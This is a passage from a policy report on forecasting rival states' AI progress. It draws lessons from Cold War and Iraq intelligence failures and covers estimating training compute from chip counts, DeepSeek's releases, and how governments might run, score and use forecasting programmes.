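Differences in access to secrets explain little of this. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated these missiles more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range ones. The Americans disagreed mainly about how fast a country that could build missiles would choose to build them. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, gave the highest numbers. Its analysts mistook a Crimean War memorial for a disguised launch site, according to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*.

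Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists Soviet secrecy, thin evidence, biased analysis, real Soviet successes and deliberate deception among the causes of the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that didn't exist. A weak rival has good reason to exaggerate its strength, though people who worry about deception usually imagine a rival hiding it.

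In February 1960, specialists from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA began comparing their evidence on Soviet launch sites. In April they correctly reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational one. Higher forecasts for 1961 persisted, because having only one site in 1960 didn't rule out having a hundred the next year. Spy satellites then searched much more of the Soviet Union and settled the question.

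Secrecy did more harm outside the agencies. President Eisenhower couldn't publish the photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force, so voters didn't see the best evidence against the missile gap when John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In a draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA conceded that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it, blaming the impression made by Soviet missiles and space flights. That is a convenient excuse, but the first satellite, Sputnik, did frighten people who had never read an intelligence estimate.

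### A treaty and a germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and it took effect in 1975 (CISSM, 2013). In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organization. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a later history, calls the Soviet effort by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

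In an early Cold War estimate later released by the CIA, US analysts admitted that they had no information on Soviet production or stockpiles of biological weapons, though the country could probably mass-produce germs if it wanted to. This gave officials little to act on. Western agencies came to suspect a secret programme, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. But they didn't learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain (Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*).

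Soviet compartmentalization mattered most here. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about the highest-level decisions, so a defector could describe the laboratories in detail without knowing everything the leadership planned to do with what they produced. A forecaster who interviews someone from a foreign AI laboratory should expect that person's knowledge to be limited in the same way.

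Soviet leaders also misjudged the Americans. According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), they thought the United States would never be so foolish as to give up germ weapons, and they regarded the treaty as a worthless piece of paper. The United States had given up its germ weapons, so some of the Soviet effort was a response to an American programme that no longer existed.

Koblentz (2009) thinks US intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme was better than people commonly believe. This is plausible, since analysts correctly suspected a treaty violation. They did not know the programme's scale, and satellite images reveal less about a vaccine factory than about a missile base.

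### Aluminium tubes for Iraq

Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US agencies judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. They treated the tubes as strong evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

The government's centrifuge specialists, who worked for the Energy Department, disagreed. They thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges but well suited to artillery rockets. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, the same as a rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the specialists' view and also doubted that Iraq had restarted the programme. The Energy Department still believed it had, because of other evidence. After the invasion, investigators found that the tubes had been for rockets.

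Everyone with access to the full estimate could read these dissents, so compartmentalization was not the main cause, although the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the CIA had commissioned tests of the tubes without involving the Energy Department. Analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, who were supposed to know about rockets, also made a simple error when they said the tubes were far too precise for use in them. The Robb–Silberman commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that the analysts didn't know an American rocket used the same alloy and similarly tight tolerances.

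The estimate's phrase "most agencies" also hid where the expertise lay, because it counted an agency with no centrifuge engineers the same as the one that employed them. The public version was worse because it said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, without explaining that these specialists included the government's main centrifuge experts.

Compartmentalization did more damage to the estimate of Iraq's biological weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile germ laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence wouldn't let the Americans question him directly before the war. Some CIA officers doubted his story, but not everyone who relied on it heard about their doubts, and analysts thought other sources had confirmed it. According to Koblentz, investigators later found that every US allegation about Iraqi biological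 weapons activity was wrong.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear work the intelligence agencies had missed. That failure helps explain their later error. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again, so when they found little evidence of weapons programmes in 2002, many assumed that Iraq was hiding them well. Team B had reasoned the same way about Soviet submarine detection.

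### Testing the models a rival releases

Forecasters know more about Chinese AI than analysts knew about Biopreparat, because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download. Officials at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can run these models on their own computers without asking permission.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, a much larger gap than DeepSeek's own results had suggested. Neither side is neutral, since DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead. CAISI's figure is still the better guide, because its testers put both countries' models through the same tests. If the length of task that models can complete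 doubles every 4.3 months, an eight-month lead means completing tasks about 3.6 times as long.

These gaps are between released models, but the minister also cares about hidden ones. To estimate the gap between each side's best models, a forecaster should take the public gap, add the time American companies hold their models back, and subtract the time Chinese companies do. If those delays are three months and one month, an eight-month public gap becomes ten months. But if a Chinese company started holding back its best model for nine months so that the state could use it first, the true gap would be only two months. Tests of released models would not show the change until that model came out.

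When scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, it can be a sign of a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. The inference worked because physicists had been publishing freely until then and had no commercial reason to stop. An AI company might stop publishing for commercial reasons, so its silence would be stronger evidence if its researchers also stopped attending conferences and its job advertisements started to require security clearances.

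### From chips to computing power

Forecasters can also use the number of chips a rival has to estimate how much computation it could put into a training run. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the rival achieves, and the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. It achieves 35% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

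20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 operations

The same computing power goes further each year because researchers find better ways to train models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Intelligence agencies would naturally put most of their effort into counting chips, but a chip count doesn't capture this gain.

| Change to the example | Equivalent computing power with the original methods |
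|---|---|
| None | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| The laboratory achieves 50% of top speed | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| It has twice as many chips | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Its methods are a year better | 3.3 × 10^26 |

Missing half the chips therefore distorts the estimate about as much as being wrong by four and a half months about how advanced the laboratory's methods are. This comparison is rough, because the sixfold figure is an average and some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Still, a good description of the training method might be more useful than the location of another warehouse of chips.

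Even counting a foreign state's AI chips is hard. US export controls limit what Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, can sell to China, but smugglers bring in some of the restricted chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips.

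A laboratory can also rent chips abroad without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent chips abroad. If Moonshot loses that access and its releases don't slow down, forecasters can infer that it probably has more chips at home, or better methods, than outsiders thought.

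Satellite pictures can set an upper limit on the number of chips a data centre could run. Epoch AI estimates data centres' power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 280-megawatt site could run about 200,000 chips, though its capacity doesn't show what they are doing.

### What DeepSeek's releases did to expectations

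In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model that December and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

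DeepSeek's reported cost of about $5.6 million for training V3 covered only the final training run, not the research, the failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. Many people then overcorrected by taking it as the price of catching up with America. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost that fitted the existing trend. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but later measurements agree quite well with his estimate of the gap. Much of the surprise came from low expectations.

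DeepSeek published enough about V3 for others to check the computing formula. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses) per token (a piece of text). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that can do about 10^15 operations a second, which would be about 10^25 operations at top speed. The chips therefore averaged about 33% of their top speed, close to the 35% in the example.

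The formula works well when the company supplies the numbers, but much less well for an outsider. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, but DeepSeek used only 2,048 to train V3. Anyone who assumed that it used all 50,000 for the same length of time would have overestimated V3's training computation 24-fold.

An analyst who assumed that a top laboratory needed people with American training would have underrated DeepSeek, much as US officials underrated Soviet physicists. Hiring records could have corrected that assumption in advance. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

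### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders also misjudge models built in their own country. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

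Forecasters often use American models to judge how much computing power a capability requires, so an error about those models also affects their estimate of a rival. Suppose they think the leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory with 20,000 chips then seems to have less than a fifth of the computing power it needs, and better methods would take nearly a year to make up the difference. If the leading model really took 9 × 10^25 operations, the laboratory needs only 1.7 times what it has, and could make up the difference in three or four months.

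Kaplan was describing one company's models, and other companies may use more. It is still worth counting chips, because a shortage this year may mean worse methods next year. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas.

### Warning signs

The most common fault in these cases is assuming that a rival will take as long as one's own side did. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told Truman that it had to project the Soviet programme forward from American, British and Canadian experience. But a country that comes second already knows that the goal is achievable, and may have stolen or read part of the method. For AI, a small team could plan the easiest route to the capability using only the rival's chips and whatever is already public or easy to steal. If the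 team finds a route that takes six months, forecasters shouldn't predict two years merely because the first company took that long.

Forecasters can also be misled by a number that looks scientific but that nobody has checked for years, like the estimate of uranium reserves. Chip counts could easily become another such number. When a new report conflicts with one, forecasters should work out how wrong the number would have to be for the report to be true. If analysts had done this in 1947, they might have sent someone to find out how good the prewar surveys were.

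To avoid repeating Team B's mistake, analysts should write down what they will forecast if a search for a hidden data centre finds nothing. If that forecast is the same as their current one, the search is a waste of money.

Finally, officials should ask who made the forecast as well as how many people agree with it. If a group of forecasters averages 60% but its two specialists in training large models say 20%, the minister should see both numbers and the specialists' reasons. The specialists may be wrong, as the Army's rocket analysts were, so someone should also check the facts they rely on. A forecast from an agency whose budget depends on the answer needs the same check.

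## Keeping score and getting forecasts used

The ICPM, the US intelligence agencies' own prediction market, produced fairly accurate forecasts but made almost no difference to what the government did. IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office for analytic standards launched it in 2010, and traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts over its life. Yet someone interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports.

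No agency took on the market permanently. IARPA's job is to research new methods, so it needed another agency to run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, took it over and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their remit, and the funding ran out in 2020. Agencies also circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from the project's polls into a finished report.

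*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994, all but two of which have closed. Many were research projects with a planned end. The Pentagon's research agency shut one prediction market in 2003, the year it began, after an outcry over betting on national security. Ciocca and colleagues mostly blame the closures on the gap between research and everyday use, which officials call the "valley of death".

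### Why officials ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues held 25 interviews in 2021 and 2022 with people who had written or read intelligence and knew about the market or IARPA's tournament. They sorted the answers into five obstacles, and one answer could count towards several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible for the forecasts, and analysts gained nothing by using them |
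| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers didn't know what to do with a percentage |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | People didn't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to learn a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a system that recorded where they had been wrong. An analyst who never used the market had assumed its traders were bored people without real jobs.

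The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and recommendations, so the group may like crowd forecasting more than most analysts do. They mainly asked how to make new forecasting projects permanent, and relied partly on this advice to infer what had gone wrong before. With 25 people, the difference between 60% and 48% is three interviewees, so the order of the top three obstacles means little. The low figure for difficulty of use may only show that few people used the market enough to be frustrated by it.

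One interviewee argued that most big foreign-policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. This is probably true of many decisions, but not of one where a minister would act if the chance reached 30%. A forecasting office should therefore start with the decisions and look for questions whose answers could change them.

Many interviewees thought the forecasts needed a "champion", a senior official who would ask to see them. Sixty percent also wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would mention the forecasts only to comply and otherwise ignore them. Requiring an explanation seems more useful than requiring a mention, because it gives readers an argument to check.

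### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Ciocca and colleagues suggested Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. This prediction poll, which started in 2020, ranks forecasters by accuracy without paying them. By November 2021 it had more than 1,000 forecasters and 19,000 forecasts. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), a similar American programme.

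These figures measure participation. They don't show whether any minister acted on a forecast, and the ICPM had more than twice as many forecasters when it failed. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) issued a notice seeking a supplier of ready-made crowd-forecasting software. The notice didn't name Cosmic Bazaar, so the office might have wanted to replace it, improve it or build something separate. Cosmic Bazaar's current status is unclear.

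INFER grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University. A University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs opened INFER's public site in February 2022, with AI among its first topics. They planned two more platforms that year, for federal agencies, the military and intelligence staff. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

In 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar agreed to post identical questions, including some on AI, and compare the answers from their separate groups. The announcement mentioned comparing trends and disagreements but not accuracy. Brier scores for both groups would have been more useful, since a disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

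### Who keeps the record

Weather forecasters know how good their forecasts are because each one is stored with its outcome. US intelligence has no established habit of doing this, according to *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (Stratman, Patel and Scannell, 2023).

The person who keeps the record shouldn't make the forecasts or have a budget that depends on them. An inspector general's office could keep it if its staff had access to the relevant compartments. For each forecast, the keeper would store the question, its resolution rules, the date, and each person's probability before and after reading the restricted file. The keeper would also list every question the agency dropped, because an agency can look more accurate by quietly dropping the embarrassing ones.

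Forecasters should see their own scores, but managers shouldn't use a single year's scores to decide promotions. Twenty questions are too few to separate skill from luck, and people who fear for their careers will avoid hard questions.

Stratman and colleagues had the most difficulty recruiting and keeping forecasters. If a pool of twelve loses a quarter of its members each year, only about four of the original twelve will remain after four years. The pool's track record is then better evidence about the agency's methods than about any particular forecaster. Some of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees suggested asking short-term questions, so that people see results quickly, and encouraging friendly competition between agencies.

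### Sealed forecasts

If a government announces in 2029 that its forecasters predicted an attack, the public can't tell whether they wrote the prediction before or after it. An agency can solve this by sealing the forecast:

1. It writes a file with the question, the resolution rules, the date and the probability, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula such as SHA-256 that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. This string is the file's fingerprint.
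3. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret.
4. When the secret no longer matters, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the formula again and check that the fingerprint matches.

Changing one digit of the forecast would produce a completely different fingerprint, so the agency can't alter the file unnoticed afterwards. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the forecast. Without it, someone who knew the wording could try all 101 whole percentages in an instant and see which one matched.

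An agency could still cheat by sealing ten forecasts, from 5% to 95%, and later opening only the best one. To prevent this, the record keeper should confirm that each question has only one sealed forecast per date, and the agency should eventually open every forecast. The agency should also publish the same number of fingerprints on the same day every month, using dummy files if necessary. Otherwise a sudden burst of fingerprints would show that something had happened.

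A seal proves when the agency wrote the forecast, but not that anyone told the minister. The minister's office could sign the file before the agency seals it.

### Scoring outcomes that stay secret

The record keeper can work inside the restricted network to score a question whose outcome is secret, but telling forecasters their scores can reveal the outcome. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.200 over 19 questions and gave the twentieth event a 30% chance. The average will rise to 0.2145 if the event happened and fall to 0.1945 if it didn't.

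The keeper can avoid this by releasing scores once a year, combining at least ten secret questions in each score, and rounding to two decimal places. Ten yes-or-no outcomes can combine in 1,024 ways, and many combinations give the same rounded score.

Sometimes even the cleared adjudicator isn't sure what happened, such as whether a water company's pumps failed because of an attack or a software fault. The adjudicator can then give a probability that it was an attack, say 80%, instead of voiding the question. A forecast of 70% would score 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.17. The forecaster still does best by being honest, as long as the adjudicator's probabilities are well calibrated.

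### How many questions it takes

Suppose an agency wants to know whether its cleared pool forecasts better than the public crowd. Both groups answer the same questions, and for each question the agency subtracts one Brier score from the other. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The agency hopes to detect an average advantage of 0.03, for example 0.16 against 0.19.

Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

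n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 170

With 170 questions, though, the agency would miss a real advantage of 0.03 about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below the threshold for statistical significance by chance. The agency needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, because the 1.96 in the calculation rises to 2.80.

| True advantage | Spread of the differences | Questions for an 80% chance | Years at 20 questions a year |
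|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 350 | 17 |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 87 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 87 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3,140 | 157 |

No agency can wait 17 years to find out whether its forecasters are any good. Splitting each subject into five questions would give 100 questions a year, but forecasts on related questions tend to be right or wrong together. If the score differences within a subject have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 questions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the test still takes more than ten years.

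Working with allies would help more. Ten agencies that each resolve 20 unrelated questions a year could together reach 350 in under two years if they used similar methods. They would need to share only the pairs of scores, not the questions. All of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees supported inviting allies to take part in forecasting, mainly for their different points of view.

An agency can also act before it has a statistically significant result. Suppose the cleared pool leads by 0.03 after three years and 60 questions. If the agency had no opinion beforehand, there is about an 88% chance that the pool really is better. That might justify keeping the twelve forecasters, though perhaps not clearing another forty.

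### What the minister should read

The officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed generally preferred percentages to words. They also wanted to know who had made the forecast, why someone had asked the question and how the number had changed over time. Nearly all thought analysts who disagreed with the crowd should explain why.

One official suggested rounding forecasts to the nearest 5%. Rounding 62% to 60% does little harm, but rounding could mislead a minister about a rare disaster. A 1% chance of an AI-assisted power cut would become zero, and a 3% chance would become 5%, the level at which the minister orders emergency work.

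A forecast for the minister could fit on one page, like this invented example:

| Part | What it says |
|---|---|
| Question | Will criminals have the use of an AI model that can break into a typical water company by the end of 2027? |
| Number | 20%, up from 12% last quarter |
| Range | A test next month will probably move it to about 10% or 40% |
| Dissent | Two of the twelve forecasters say 45%, because they expect a capable model to be available for download by spring. The other ten average 15% |
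| Evidence not seen | One company refused to share its test logs, and the intelligence agency withheld the source of one report |
| Action | At 15%, replace the oldest pump controllers. At 30%, also disconnect remote access |

The dissent matters because the minister would disconnect remote access if the two forecasters were right. The minister can ask someone to check whether that model is coming. The list of missing evidence is also useful because a phone call to the company might improve the forecast more than another round of discussion.

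The thresholds come from comparing costs. Replacing the controllers, for example, might cost £30 million and prevent £200 million of damage if criminals get such a model. The work is then worthwhile if the probability of their getting one is above 30/200, or 15%. Officials should set these thresholds before they see the forecast and keep them from the forecasters. A forecaster who knows that 15% will trigger a £30 million programme might be tempted to say 14% or 16%.

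Several officials wanted forecasts in briefings that leaders already read, such as the President's Daily Brief, and some suggested publishing updates at set times. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said analysts would have found ICPM forecasts easier to use if they could cite them in the form intelligence reports require. Adding a reference number and a standard citation to each page would fix that with little effort.

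### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the pool tells the minister there is a 40% chance that criminals will shut down a water company this year. The minister pays for emergency work that cuts the chance to 10%, and no attack follows. The warning was right and useful, but it looks like a false alarm.

A warning also scores worse if it leads the minister to reduce the risk. If the true chance falls to 10%, a forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. Forecasters who care about their scores will learn to warn less, or to guess what the minister will do.

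To avoid this, the pool can give two forecasts: 40% if the minister doesn't order the work by 1 March, and 10% if the minister does. The record keeper scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. The 30-point gap is also the pool's estimate of how much the work would lower the probability.

But these conditional forecasts can mislead. Forecasters may reason that the minister would order the work only after seeing an alarming intercept. They might then give a 30% chance of an attack if the work goes ahead and 20% if it doesn't, which could look as though the work caused attacks. Forecasters should therefore be asked how much the work would change the chance of an attack if everything else stayed the same, though nobody can observe the same company both with and without the work.

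The minister can sometimes get around this by drawing lots. If there are 100 similar water companies and only enough engineers to protect 50 this year, the minister can choose the first 50 at random. The pool forecasts the number of break-ins in each group, and the keeper can score both forecasts. Companies in obvious danger should still go first, and the minister can draw lots to order the rest.

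Comparing people who heeded a warning with people who ignored it is also informative. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the new year, and few serious failures followed. Countries that did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software others had repaired.

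Preventive action makes questions about harm harder to score than questions about capabilities. New pump controllers may stop an attack, but they don't change whether a model could pass a fixed test. Similarly, if everyone responds to the cryptography warnings of December 2026 by switching to new systems in time, there may never be an attack, but Anthropic and OpenAI could eventually publish their methods and show whether the danger was real.

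### Who could run it

The United States has two new bodies that could ask for such forecasts. On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models.

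Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the task force's plan for a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Those warnings could help forecasters estimate how often incidents happen and help adjudicators resolve questions.

With Clayton in charge, the task force has the kind of senior champion the interviewees wanted. But its 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and a pool that resolves 20 questions a year would resolve only about seven in that time. The task force could set up a forecasting system, but somebody else would have to run it after that date.

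The other body is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A law enacted in December 2025 required the Pentagon to create it by 1 April 2026, with quarterly meetings and a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarizes the provision. The committee's tasks include forecasting AI development and assessing adversaries' progress, according to the legal site Lawfare. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that backed the provision, also lists timelines for artificial general intelligence among the tasks.

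The legal mandate is an advantage. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that only what the law requires gets done. But senior officials who meet four times a year won't have time to keep forecasts up to date, and would be more useful choosing the questions and setting the thresholds. The forecasters should also work outside the Pentagon, because its budget may depend on how threatening its rivals look, as the Air Force's may have when it overestimated Soviet missiles.

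A poll would also be legally safer than a market. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section titled "Prohibition on participation in prediction markets". The section may well be aimed at betting for real money, but an agency planning even a play-money market would need to check whether it applies.

When Samotin and colleagues asked who should own a future system, respondents most often chose ODNI, with ten votes, and the National Intelligence Council, which is part of ODNI, with eight. The council has already given up one forecasting market, so a new system would need its own staff and a budget that doesn't depend on a research programme. Clayton heads both ODNI and the task force, so is well placed to provide the staff and budget before the 120 days end.
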